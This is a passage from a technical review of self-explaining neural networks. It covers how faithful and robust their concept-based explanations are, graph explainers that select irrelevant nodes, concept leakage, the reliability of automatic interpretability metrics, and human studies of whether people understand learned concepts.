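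To test the final sum, they perturbed the activations and relevance scores directly, without changing the image. Accuracy collapsed at moderate perturbation strengths but recovered at the highest ones, where high activations and relevance scores had become low and low ones high, and the two reversals largely cancelled out. The worked example shows how accuracy can survive a complete reversal of the explanation. If every activation and every relevance score for the 7 is replaced with one minus its value, the class scores change from 1.9 and −0.1 to 2.0 and 0. The score for "7" is still 2.0 higher than the other, but most of its support now comes from concept 2 instead of concept 1.

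Pepe and colleagues also call SENNs "quite robust" because theirs kept 97% accuracy at an attack strength that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 30%. The 30% comes from another paper, where the attack directly targeted the classification. The attacks on the SENN instead used a reconstruction error to make the final changes to the images, so they were probably less effective.

### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

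A more serious failure can occur in self-explaining networks for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Unlike a SENN, these networks use an extractor to select a few nodes as the explanation and a classifier to make the prediction from those nodes. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that the selected nodes can be irrelevant to the task even when every prediction is correct.

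In the simplest example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, so these two nodes carry no information about the answer. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "more blue". The explanation never includes a red or blue node, although the decision depends entirely on them.

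Training may even favour this solution. Many such networks are penalised for every node they select, and a single node that encodes the answer keeps that penalty as low as possible. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for five existing designs, such explanations can achieve the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes that uninformative nodes like these appear in every graph and that the extractor makes all-or-nothing selections.

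The closest equivalent in a SENN is the network described earlier whose activations are all 1. Its concepts are equally present in every image, as the green and violet nodes are in every graph, so the parametrizer alone determines the output. But the robustness and reconstruction losses both penalise that network, and its explanation at least shows the relevance scores that determine the answer.

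Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to produce such explanations to see whether existing tests could detect them. These networks' accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than that of normally trained ones. Most faithfulness tests alter the part of the graph outside the explanation and check whether the prediction changes. If it does, the explanation left out something important. However, each test makes only one kind of alteration.

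Suppose a graph has five red nodes and three blue ones, so the explanation is the green node. Removing edges has no effect, because the extractor only counts nodes. Removing everything except the green node doesn't change the prediction either, because zero blue nodes are not more than zero red ones. But removing only the red nodes leaves three blue nodes and no red ones, which flips the prediction.

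Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose a test that keeps the explanation and tries many combinations of the remaining nodes and edges. In their experiments on the red and blue graphs, with 50 alterations per graph, this test rejected 48% to 49% of the misleading explanations, while a test that removes edges at random rejected 0% to 11%. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, both tests rejected nearly all the misleading explanations. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) had already found that an explanation can do well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another.

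Misleading explanations also appeared without deliberate manipulation. The networks in the table were trained normally, with settings that encouraged short explanations. The proof covers five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN.

| Task | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by the new test | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
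| Digits as graphs | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Digits as graphs | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentiment of sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| Sentiment of sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

The same design can give good explanations on one task and meaningless ones on another. The last row shows a limit of the test, since an explanation that includes everything leaves nothing to alter and always passes. The test can also reject a good explanation if the altered graph is so unlike the training data that the network behaves erratically.

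These results show that an explanation can be built into a SENN's prediction and still not reveal what the prediction depends on. They don't establish how often SENNs produce such explanations.

### Is it a fault if relevance scores hardly change?

If a trained SENN's relevance scores really are nearly constant, the model fails to deliver what the 2018 paper promised. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted coefficients that "adapt dynamically to the input". A parametrizer whose output never changes wastes most of the model's capacity, and a user who sees relevance scores beside each prediction may wrongly assume that the scores are specific to that case.

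Constant scores can also make concepts harder to understand. For example, a medical model might treat high blood pressure as more dangerous for patients with diabetes. A SENN with responsive scores could have one concept for blood pressure and give it a higher relevance score when the patient is diabetic, which a doctor could see and question. With constant scores, the encoder would have to learn something like "high blood pressure, especially in a diabetic" as a single concept, which could produce the same predictions but would hide the interaction inside the encoder.

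On the other hand, a model with constant scores is much easier to understand as a whole. It is linear in its concepts, so with twelve concepts and ten digits, a table of 120 numbers describes everything after the encoder. This answers the NeurIPS referee who objected that a SENN is interpretable only in a tiny region around each input. Readers also don't need to combine many individual explanations into a general picture, which *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) warns may be uninformative for graph networks.

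Li and colleagues present their fixed table as an advantage because it shows which prototypes represent which class. With it, PrototypeDL was about as accurate on MNIST as a similar ordinary network (99.22% versus 99.23%). Q-SENN also uses fixed class weights by design. Fixed weights may be less accurate on harder tasks or when the concepts are raw features, as the ordinary Cox model was on data with nonlinear risks.

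Constant scores are easier to justify when they don't reduce accuracy and people can understand the concepts. The designer could then replace the parametrizer with the table and say openly that the weights are the same for everyone. But all the information about an individual case would come from the concept activations, which Zheng and colleagues found to be the easiest part of the explanation to change.

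## Comparing learned concepts with human labels and automatic measures

If a SENN's relevance scores barely change across inputs, its explanations are only as good as its concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola judged concepts by eye, which is practical for five concepts but not for hundreds, so later researchers looked for automatic measures.

The most direct way to score learned concepts is to compare them with human labels such as "this image contains a loop". Researchers correlate each concept's activation with each label over many images, and a correlation near 1 suggests that the label is a good name for the concept. If nobody has labelled the images, researchers can instead use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well a phrase fits a picture. They can also measure how much two concepts overlap, which requires no labels. If each concept counts as either present or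 absent in an image, the overlap is the number of images containing both concepts divided by the number containing at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard index, is 1 for duplicates and 0 for concepts that never occur together.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the concept. A concept that responds to loops will correlate with the label "loop", but so will one that responds to the whole digits 0, 6, 8 and 9.

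### Loops and lines in handwritten digits

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, trained a SENN with five concepts on MNIST and compared its concepts with four human ones: loops, vertical lines, horizontal lines and curvature. Their paper is mainly about a post-hoc method for finding human concepts inside a network. For loops, for example, the user supplies images with and without them. The method then takes the network's internal representation of a new image and computes its average similarity to the representations of the examples with loops, minus its average similarity to those of the examples without. This difference, called the concept density, is high when the network represents the image much as it represents images with loops.

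They then correlated these densities with the SENN's relevance scores across the test images:

| SENN concept | Loop | Vertical line | Horizontal line | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| 3 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.33 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.00 | −0.63 | 0.07 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar match concept 2 with vertical lines, concept 3 with horizontal lines and concept 5 with loops. They describe concepts 1 and 4 as "not well covered" by the human concepts. Those two could still be intelligible, since there are only four human labels, and they leave out easily understood features such as slant and stroke thickness.

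The three matches are also weaker than they look, because the labels depend only on the digit. Every 8 counts as having a loop, and every 1, 4 and 7 as having a vertical line, however the writer drew it. Every digit except 1, 4 and 7 counts as curved, so "curvature" means "no vertical line". This is why concept 2 has almost opposite correlations with those two labels, 0.71 and −0.69. The labels can't be used to tell a concept for vertical strokes from a concept for "1, 4 or 7".

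Another problem is that the correlations use relevance scores, not activations. The correlation of 0.71 therefore shows that the network weights concept 2 more heavily for images with vertical lines, but not that concept 2 responds to vertical lines, which is what a user would want to know.

The choice does provide some evidence about input sensitivity. A constant score cannot correlate with anything, so the relevance scores in this comparison must have varied between images. But the published formula does not specify which of a concept's ten relevance scores it uses. If it uses the one for the predicted digit, a fixed table of scores could produce all of these correlations.

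Crabbé and van der Schaar also measured overlap, but only between the human concepts as an ordinary classifier represents them. Curvature and loops overlapped strongly, as they should, because the five digits labelled as having a loop are all among the seven labelled as curved. If all digits were equally common, a perfect classifier would give a Jaccard index of about 0.71. The same calculation on learned concepts could check whether DiSENN's concepts overlap less than a SENN's, a question the Amsterdam students judged from pictures.

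### Concepts for driving scenes

*C-SENN* applies the idea to traffic photographs from BDD-OIA, a much harder dataset. The task is to decide which of four actions are possible: going forward, stopping, turning right or turning left. Annotators also labeled each image for 21 concepts, such as "green light" and "good visibility", but C-SENN does not use these labels in training.

The original SENN could not run on this dataset. Its decoder would need very many parameters to reconstruct a street scene. Its robustness loss also requires the encoder's Jacobian, which has 3,920 entries per image on MNIST with five concepts and would have 63 million for a one-megapixel colour photograph with 21 concepts.

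Sawada and Nakamura had already avoided both problems with M-SENN ("modified SENN"). M-SENN starts from the image features of Faster R-CNN, an existing object detector, and its robustness loss compares gradients with respect to those features instead of the pixels. If the gradients match exactly for the features, they also match for the pixels, because the chain rule multiplies both by the same matrix of derivatives. A small mismatch for the features may be larger for the pixels, since the detector's features may change quickly with the pixels.

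Instead of a decoder, M-SENN has a discriminator, a small network that receives a set of concept activations and a set of image features and must decide whether they come from the same image. It can succeed only if the concepts contain information about the image, but the task doesn't require them to be understandable to people. *C-SENN* reports that M-SENN's saliency maps, which highlight the regions a concept responds to, were hard to interpret.

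C-SENN replaces the discriminator with two contrastive losses, which train a network by comparing images. The first makes concept activations similar for images with the same action label and dissimilar for images with different labels. The second, Barlow Twins, compares each photograph with a copy in which white noise covers everything outside the detected objects. It correlates every concept in the originals with every concept in the copies, and is lowest when each concept correlates perfectly with itself and not at all with the others. It therefore penalises duplicate concepts and concepts that depend on the background.

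The first of these losses made the saliency maps more local, and some concepts now picked out traffic signals and signs. Adding Barlow Twins narrowed the maps further, to areas such as the right-hand side or bottom of each object. The concepts also had little correlation with one another. Many still covered several objects at once, which the paper lists as a problem for future work.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted actions that are correct with the share of correct actions that the model predicts. The concept bottleneck model learns to predict the 21 human labels, then uses those predictions to choose the action.

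| Model | Forward | Stop | Right | Left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.110 | 0.151 | 0.367 |
| M-SENN | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.339 | 0.385 | 0.539 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.795 | 0.732 | 0.431 | 0.483 | 0.610 |
| C-SENN | 0.772 | 0.744 | 0.486 | 0.469 | 0.618 |

C-SENN is clearly more accurate than M-SENN. It leads the concept bottleneck model by only 0.008 on average and does worse on two of the four actions, and there are no figures for how much the scores vary between training runs. A plain network can represent anything that a network with concepts can, so its poor result must come from training, either because the extra losses help or because the baseline was poorly tuned. The result is therefore not evidence that concepts themselves improve accuracy.

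The 21 learned concepts correlated little with the 21 human labels. *C-SENN* concludes that the network bases its predictions on concepts other than those the annotators thought necessary, and that inspecting these concepts could lead to new insights. This conclusion has some merit, since no human label refers to the right-hand side of objects, an area that plausibly matters for a right turn.

But unintelligible concepts that capture nothing new would also have low correlations. Suppose the 21 human labels were uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, and each learned concept were a different mixture of all of them, with weights equal except in sign. Each concept's correlation with any label would then be only 0.22 in size (1/√21), even though the concepts together could contain exactly the same information as the labels. The predictions could also be just as accurate, because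 the final weights can undo the mixing.

One way to tell these cases apart is to predict each human label from all 21 concepts at once. If the labels can be predicted accurately, the network has mixed familiar information across its concepts. If they can't, but the driving predictions are still accurate, the network is using something the annotators left out. The paper does not report this test, but another of its results makes the "insight" reading less likely. A discovery about driving should not depend much on how many concepts the designer chose, yet the concepts responded to smaller areas when their number rose from 10 to 21.

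Saliency maps show where a concept responds but not what it responds to. A concept that responds to the right-hand side of a car, for example, could be responding to an edge, a shadow or perhaps a free lane. So although C-SENN's concepts are useful and distinct, we still don't know whether people can understand them. The paper says that finding out will require collaboration with psychologists and other researchers.

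### Q-SENN and its three measures

*Q-SENN* instead simplifies the weights. It starts with an ordinary image classifier, selects 50 of its features as concepts and fits a new final layer. For a dataset of 200 bird species, this layer has 10,000 possible weights, and the method keeps the 1,000 largest, an average of five per species. It sets these to the same size, keeping only their signs, and sets the rest to zero, so each feature counts for a species, against it or not at all. The method then trains the features further with these weights fixed, and repeats the whole cycle several times.

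Equal weights discourage features that detect a single class. If a feature has the same weight for four species, a higher activation raises all four scores by the same amount, so the feature cannot help distinguish them. It is more useful as an on/off signal for something the four species share.

Q-SENN's weights no longer depend on the input. The paper presents this as an advantage that "exceeds the desired stability" and makes the computationally demanding robustness loss unnecessary. But because their sensitivity to the input is exactly zero, Q-SENN cannot help determine whether a parametrizer produces informative relevance scores.

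The paper measures the three requirements that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set for concepts: fidelity, diversity and grounding. The SLDD-Model in the table is a predecessor that also uses about five features per class but lets the weights differ in size. Unless noted, the results are for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as wing colour.

| Measure | Plain network | Concept bottleneck model | SLDD-Model | Q-SENN |
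|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.7% | 82.2% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy with misleading backgrounds | 39.4% | 36.9% | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Diversity | 51.6% | 71.0% | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| Dependence on one feature | 10.4% | 6.1% | 46.9% | 30.0% |
| Alignment with attributes | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Accuracy is used to measure fidelity, on the grounds that a network cannot classify well if its concepts have lost the relevant information. Q-SENN loses little accuracy, even on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The test with misleading backgrounds is more informative about the concepts. The background matches the bird species in the training images but not in the test images. The plain network loses more than half its accuracy, while Q-SENN keeps 78% of its accuracy, which suggests that its features respond mostly to the bird.

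Diversity measures whether a class's five features respond to different parts of the image. It is 100% if the five regions do not overlap and 20% if they are identical. Because the measure compares only location, one feature for the colour of a wing and another for its shape would look like duplicates.

The paper uses two measures of grounding. One is dependence, the average share of a prediction that comes from its single largest contribution. A very high value suggests that the feature is just detecting the class. Five equal contributions would give 20%, so Q-SENN's 30% is fairly low for such a sparse model. The plain network and the bottleneck model score lower mainly because they spread each prediction over many more features.

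Alignment compares features with the bird attributes. For each feature, it subtracts the average activation on images without an attribute from the average on images with it, takes the largest difference across attributes, and divides it by the feature's overall average activation. The bottleneck model does best, but it was trained on some of these attributes.

The division raises the scores of features that are rarely active. Consider a feature that is fully active whenever an attribute is present and zero otherwise. It scores 2 if half the images have the attribute, and 10 if one image in ten does. A feature that detects just one species out of 200 scores 50 if its best attribute occurs in that species and three equally common others, even though it is the kind of class detector that the paper's method is meant to avoid. This may explain why alignment was higher without the step that makes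 the weights equal (3.1 instead of 2.2), although diversity and dependence were both worse. Equal weights may simply have led to features that are active more often.

Finally, *Q-SENN* names features without using the attribute labels. It turns each attribute into a phrase, such as "This is a photo of a red wing of a bird", and uses CLIP to score how well the phrase fits every training image. It then names each feature with the phrase whose scores rise most with the feature's activation. To check the names, the paper ranked all 312 attributes by how well they matched each feature according to the human labels. CLIP's choice ranked 43rd on average, compared with 156th or 157th for a random choice. When the ranking covered only attributes of the same type, such as wing colours, CLIP's choice had an average rank of 2.7, compared with 7.3 for a random choice. CLIP is therefore useful for suggesting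 names, but not reliable. The paper adds that only experiments with people can measure whether people find the model interpretable.

### When an activation carries more than its name

Even a concept that matches a human label almost perfectly can contain information that the label does not. Researchers call this leakage and have mostly studied it in concept bottleneck models, where every concept has a name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that recognises a person as male by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

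Leakage is possible because an activation is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose the answer to a task is "yes" whenever concept 1 or concept 2 is present, and each is present in half of all images, independently of the other. A network could give concept 1 an activation of 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. A cut-off of 0.5 would then identify concept 1 correctly in every image, but the activation alone would also reveal the answer to the task.

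Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use a similar task as an illustration and define a leakage score:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the activation, cᵢ the true concept label and y the class. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and the mutual information I is how much knowing ĉᵢ or cᵢ reduces that uncertainty. In the example, the true label of concept 1 removes 38% of the uncertainty and the activation removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion score measures how much more information the concepts carry about one another than their labels do.

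Accuracy can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes, and both predicted essentially every concept and class correctly. They then replaced the activations with the true concept values. One model stayed as accurate as its final layer could be, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of that because its final layer had been relying on leaked information. Across eight datasets, the leakage score correlated with this kind of accuracy loss, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

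Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage, including weak training on concept labels, activations that can express more than yes or no, and an incomplete set of concepts. All three apply to a SENN, because it has no concept labels, its activations are continuous, and it has only a few concepts. Its concepts can leak only once someone names them. If a user looks at a grid of 7s and decides that concept 3 means "diagonal stroke", anything else its activation reveals about the digit is leakage. Q-SENN's activations can carry less of this extra information, since about 80% of its features on CUB are nearly binary.

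Information in a SENN can also bypass the concepts, because the parametrizer computes the relevance scores directly from the image. Leakage scores computed only from the concepts don't detect this. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for another design, ECBM. The paper attributes ECBM's low score to its predicting the label from the image and not from its concepts. Likewise, a SENN whose concept activations are all 1 would have a leakage of exactly zero, although its concepts explain nothing.

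Another test for leakage doesn't require estimating mutual information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they are no longer related to the image or its class, and retrains the model. If the model still classifies images better than chance, class information must have leaked. The paper finds strong leakage in a bottleneck model that learns without human concept labels, because its final layer predicts the class from the continuous activations.

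*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga trained two models on bird photographs with only 22 labelled concepts. The model restricted to those concepts reached 47.6% accuracy, while the one with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. The second model predicted the labelled concepts almost as well as the first, and the two shared on average 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for a species. Two training runs of the first model shared 4.5.

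This is good evidence that a model can keep using its named concepts sensibly when it also has other information. But for someone reading the explanation, the extra 26 percentage points come from 500 unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial but argues that they are still useful. A SENN cannot offer even a partial explanation of this kind, because none of its concepts has a reliable name.

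In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) combine leakage with other automatic measures. They find that models with high accuracy on both concepts and classes often do badly on the remaining measures, and in particular that their concepts often respond to the wrong part of the image. For models without concept labels, one measure uses a separate vision model to compare the image regions to which a concept responds and calculate how similar they are. This measure could apply to the concepts of C-SENN or Q-SENN, though a person may be unable to name a concept even when the vision model rates its regions as similar.

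### Testing the scores

Automatic scores need checking too. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) propose two tests for any score that rates how well a label describes a unit in a network. One removes the correct label from half of the images it applies to, which makes it too narrow. The other adds the label to random images until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores they tested on real vision and language networks, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index, F1 and AUPRC. The table shows how often four of the scores fell.

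| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Jaccard index | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Share of top-activating examples that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |

The third score never detects a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to cats and dogs, all of its top-activating examples are animals, so "animal" fits as well as "pet". Users of a SENN face the same problem because they name its concepts from grids of top-activating examples. Only images with low activations could rule out the broader names.

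Q-SENN's alignment measure is based on the difference in average activation, which often fails to detect labels that are too narrow. Dividing by the feature's average does not help, because it scales the scores of all the feature's labels equally. The correlations reported by Crabbé and van der Schaar and by *C-SENN* are a better choice, though Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their own tests is necessary but not sufficient.

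An automatic score can also be high for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on text that activated them, then used the descriptions to predict where else the features would be active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores were close to chance in a control that gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared.

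The random networks' features were easy to describe because most responded to a single word or part of a word. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this. A high score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the network learned it or that it matters for what the network does.

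An equivalent control for a SENN would freeze a random encoder, train the rest of the network, and compare the random encoder's concepts with the same human labels. If these concepts matched loops and lines about as well as trained concepts do, the matches would reflect the shapes of the digits rather than what the encoder had learned. Neither Crabbé and van der Schaar nor *C-SENN* reports such a control. The result for language models may not carry over to SENNs. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between trained and random networks in their smallest models, and a SENN's encoder is far smaller than those.

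Average interpretability scores can also mislead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that researchers usually weight all of an autoencoder's features equally, although a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activation. In the autoencoders they tested, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input. The features with the most activation were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. For a SENN, it would make sense to weight each concept by the average size of its contributions. Crabbé and van der Schaar found names for three of five concepts but do not report how much each one contributes, so the two without names could account for most of the network's predictions.

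## Studies that ask people to interpret the concepts

Automatic scores cannot show whether people understand a SENN's concepts, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did not ask anyone to interpret them. They relied on their own reading of two digits ("diagonal strokes") and some CIFAR-10 photographs. In the photographs they saw concepts dominated by colours and patterns, including one for stripes and vertical lines. They also used the concepts to explain why the network had classified a deer as a ship, and suggested that the blue background, which counted against "deer", caused the error.

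The story about the deer is plausible, and a good explanation should reveal this kind of thing. But Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had built the network and knew the right answer before they looked. Someone else might look at a grid of mostly blue pictures and think of water, the sky or just the colour. The Amsterdam students, who found few explanations that made sense, were also judging a model they had built.

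The studies below tested methods other than SENNs for explaining image classifiers through concepts, prototypes or heat maps. None showed a SENN's concepts to outside participants, so they are only indirect evidence about SENNs.

### What the tasks measure

| Task | What a good result shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a concept's images are | People see a common pattern | Two people can give the same high rating to different patterns |
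| Name the concept | People agree on the pattern | A broad name such as "bird" fits many concepts, and a fixed list of names makes agreement easier |
| Pick the image that does not belong | The concept's images look alike | The odd image may stand out for an unrelated reason, such as a dark background |
| Predict the model's output | The explanation conveys what the model does | The model is usually right, so people can succeed by working out the right answer themselves |
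| Tell right predictions from wrong ones | The explanation helps people decide when to trust the model | People who know the subject can ignore the explanation |

Participants can do well on the first three tasks without learning anything about how the network uses a concept. For example, everyone who sees concept 3's grid of 7's might rate it highly, call it "seven" and spot a 0 placed among the images, even if the encoder responds only to the horizontal dash.

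There are therefore three separate questions: whether people agree on what a concept is, whether they are right about what it does in the model, and whether relevance scores help them predict the model's behavior. Most of the evidence is about the first question.

### Do people agree on what a concept is?

The easiest test is to give people a description of a concept and ask whether it fits. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020) reports such a survey for FLINT, which trains a classifier together with a second network that explains it. FLINT's learned "attributes" play the role of a SENN's concepts. Twenty people judged descriptions of ten attributes learned from QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. For each attribute and relevant class, they saw the three sketches that activated the attribute most, along with altered versions that activated it even more strongly.

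A procedure makes the altered versions by starting with a faint copy of a sketch and changing it to raise the activation. Seeing them can change how a reader interprets an attribute. For one attribute learned from pictures of clothing, the top-activating examples were high-heeled sandals, but the altered images suggested something narrower, a thin diagonal stroke with empty space around it.

FLINT's designers wrote the descriptions and deliberately made 40% of them wrong. Participants agreed with the correct descriptions 77.5% of the time and with the wrong ones 8.8% of the time, so they did not accept whatever they read. But the survey tested whether participants would accept the designers' reading, not whether they would have reached it themselves. Most people would probably accept several different descriptions of the 2018 grid of 7's. The designers also chose which ten of the 24 attributes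 to include.

*Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests BotCL, a model that learns concepts without labels, as a SENN does, but also marks where in the image each concept occurs and has fixed class weights. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at test images with one concept's region highlighted. They chose phrases from a fixed list to describe the concept, or "None of them" if they saw nothing consistent. Twenty people judged each concept for MNIST and thirty judged each one for bird photographs. Wang and colleagues also ran the task with regions they had marked by hand and with random scribbles.

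| Dataset | Highlighted regions | Responses that found a fitting phrase | Pairs of responses that matched exactly | Overlap between concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Marked by hand | 100% | 83.8% | 0.071 |
| MNIST | BotCL | 82.5% | 58.1% | 0.199 |
| MNIST | Random scribbles | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.438 |
| Birds | Marked by hand | 94.9% | 59.5% | 0.512 |
| Birds | BotCL | 87.4% | 53.0% | 0.549 |
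| Birds | Random scribbles | 21.2% | 19.8% | 0.574 |

People clearly saw something consistent in BotCL's concepts. For the birds, they agreed on the concepts almost as often as on the regions marked by hand. The gap is wider for the digits, which are closer to the 2018 setting. Agreement also varied widely between digit concepts, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, so the average obscures some concepts that people could not agree on. The overlap column is little help in judging the bird concepts, because even random scribbles score nearly as well as regions marked by hand.

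Wang and colleagues think one of the digit concepts may respond to the absence of a stroke that would complete a circle. When they switched it off for a 7, the decoder drew a circle at the top, and the digit looked more like a 9. A missing circle is a reasonable thing for a classifier to detect, but the concept is hard to name because few people would think of a missing circle when looking at a 7.

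Wang and colleagues compared BotCL with a SENN only on accuracy. They left the SENN out of a test on computer-drawn shapes because the test compares regions and the SENN's concepts cover the whole image. Their study with people asked about highlighted regions, so including the SENN would have caused the same problem.

Other tasks need only whole images. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, gave 72 people 18 questions each. Participants had to find an intruder among a concept's images, choose an image that would complete the set, or name the concept. Like a SENN, the model they tested, LCBM, multiplies concept scores by weights computed for each image and adds up the results. Its concept scores are either 0 or 1, unlike a SENN's activations. Each weight depends on a longer description of the concept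 in that image, so a "vehicle" concept could count differently depending on the vehicle's size or colour.

Participants did better with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's. De Santis and colleagues report gains in accuracy of up to 25% at finding the intruder and up to 64% at completing the set. Different people also gave more similar names to the same concept, by up to 0.35 on a similarity scale. The gain may be larger for completing the set because an intruder can stand out for many reasons, whereas choosing a new member requires some idea of what the concept includes.

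BotCL did well in its designers' study but badly in this one. The number of concepts may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues used 50 for natural images and found that too few made the concepts worse, while De Santis and colleagues allowed only 15 to 30 on several datasets.

De Santis and colleagues trained a SENN but tested it only automatically. Its concepts matched human labels better than BotCL's did on all five labelled datasets. For pairs of digits, the F1 score was 0.58 for the SENN, at most 0.45 for BotCL and 0.81 for LCBM. The study with people compared LCBM only with BotCL, because they regarded BotCL as the state of the art. A SENN might also have done better than BotCL with people, but nobody has tested this.

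### When concepts start as words

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, avoid the problem of naming learned concepts by starting with names. In their post-hoc method, the language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak". A segmentation model then searches the images for these attributes, and the method keeps those that occur often enough and cover enough of the object. Finally, the method finds a direction in the classifier's internal representation for each remaining attribute.

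Elisha and colleagues used two automatic measures of concept quality and tested understandability with 58 people. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching set from five sets of example images, each showing a concept of the same class. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in a word or two. The researchers then used a language tool to measure how similar the descriptions were. The comparison methods, ACE and MCD, discover concepts without starting from words.

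| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The last two columns are the most informative about agreement. For ACE and MCD, descriptions of the same concept were only slightly more alike than descriptions of different concepts of the same class, with differences of 0.07 and 0.08. People may have been using words that fit the class in general. The difference for ConEx was 0.24.

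People can also recognise a concept without being able to find it in a new image, so a study that tests only recognition can miss differences between methods. Participants recognised MCD's concepts at least as often as ACE's but matched them correctly much less often. Only the difference in matching was statistically significant.

The matching scores are hard to interpret. Participants could choose up to three of the five sets, and Elisha and colleagues do not explain how they scored multiple choices. A participant guessing at random would include the right set 60% of the time with three choices but only 20% with one. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores, although it covers only five classes.

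More than a quarter of the matches were wrong, even though these concepts, unlike a SENN's, began as ordinary phrases.

### FaCT: ratings from 38 people

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, tested concepts that a network had learned without any words. Like a SENN, FaCT makes each class score an exact sum of concept contributions, and the weight of each concept depends on the input. Its concepts come from a sparse autoencoder placed inside a B-cos network, an image classifier whose output can be broken down exactly into contributions from its inputs. FaCT can therefore also divide each concept's activation among the pixels to map where the concept occurs.

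Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 100 concepts at random from an early layer and 100 from a late one. Random selection improves on earlier practice because it prevents researchers from showing only their best examples. For comparison, they drew 30 channels from each layer of the original B-cos network. A channel is a single unit of the network's ordinary representation and was not trained to stand for a concept.

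The 38 volunteers saw the ten images that most strongly activated each concept and rated, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent the concept was. An introduction showed them examples of good and bad concepts and explained that a concept could be clear even if it was hard to put into words. Each person answered 46 questions. Each FaCT concept had a version with the maps and a version without, and nobody saw both.

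In both layers, participants rated FaCT's concepts as far more interpretable than the network's own channels. This is good evidence that the autoencoder produced more coherent concepts than those channels, but they are an easy baseline to beat. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also compared FaCT with two established concept methods, CRAFT and CRP, but only with an automatic score. Because participants did not name the concepts, a high rating does not show that they saw the same pattern.

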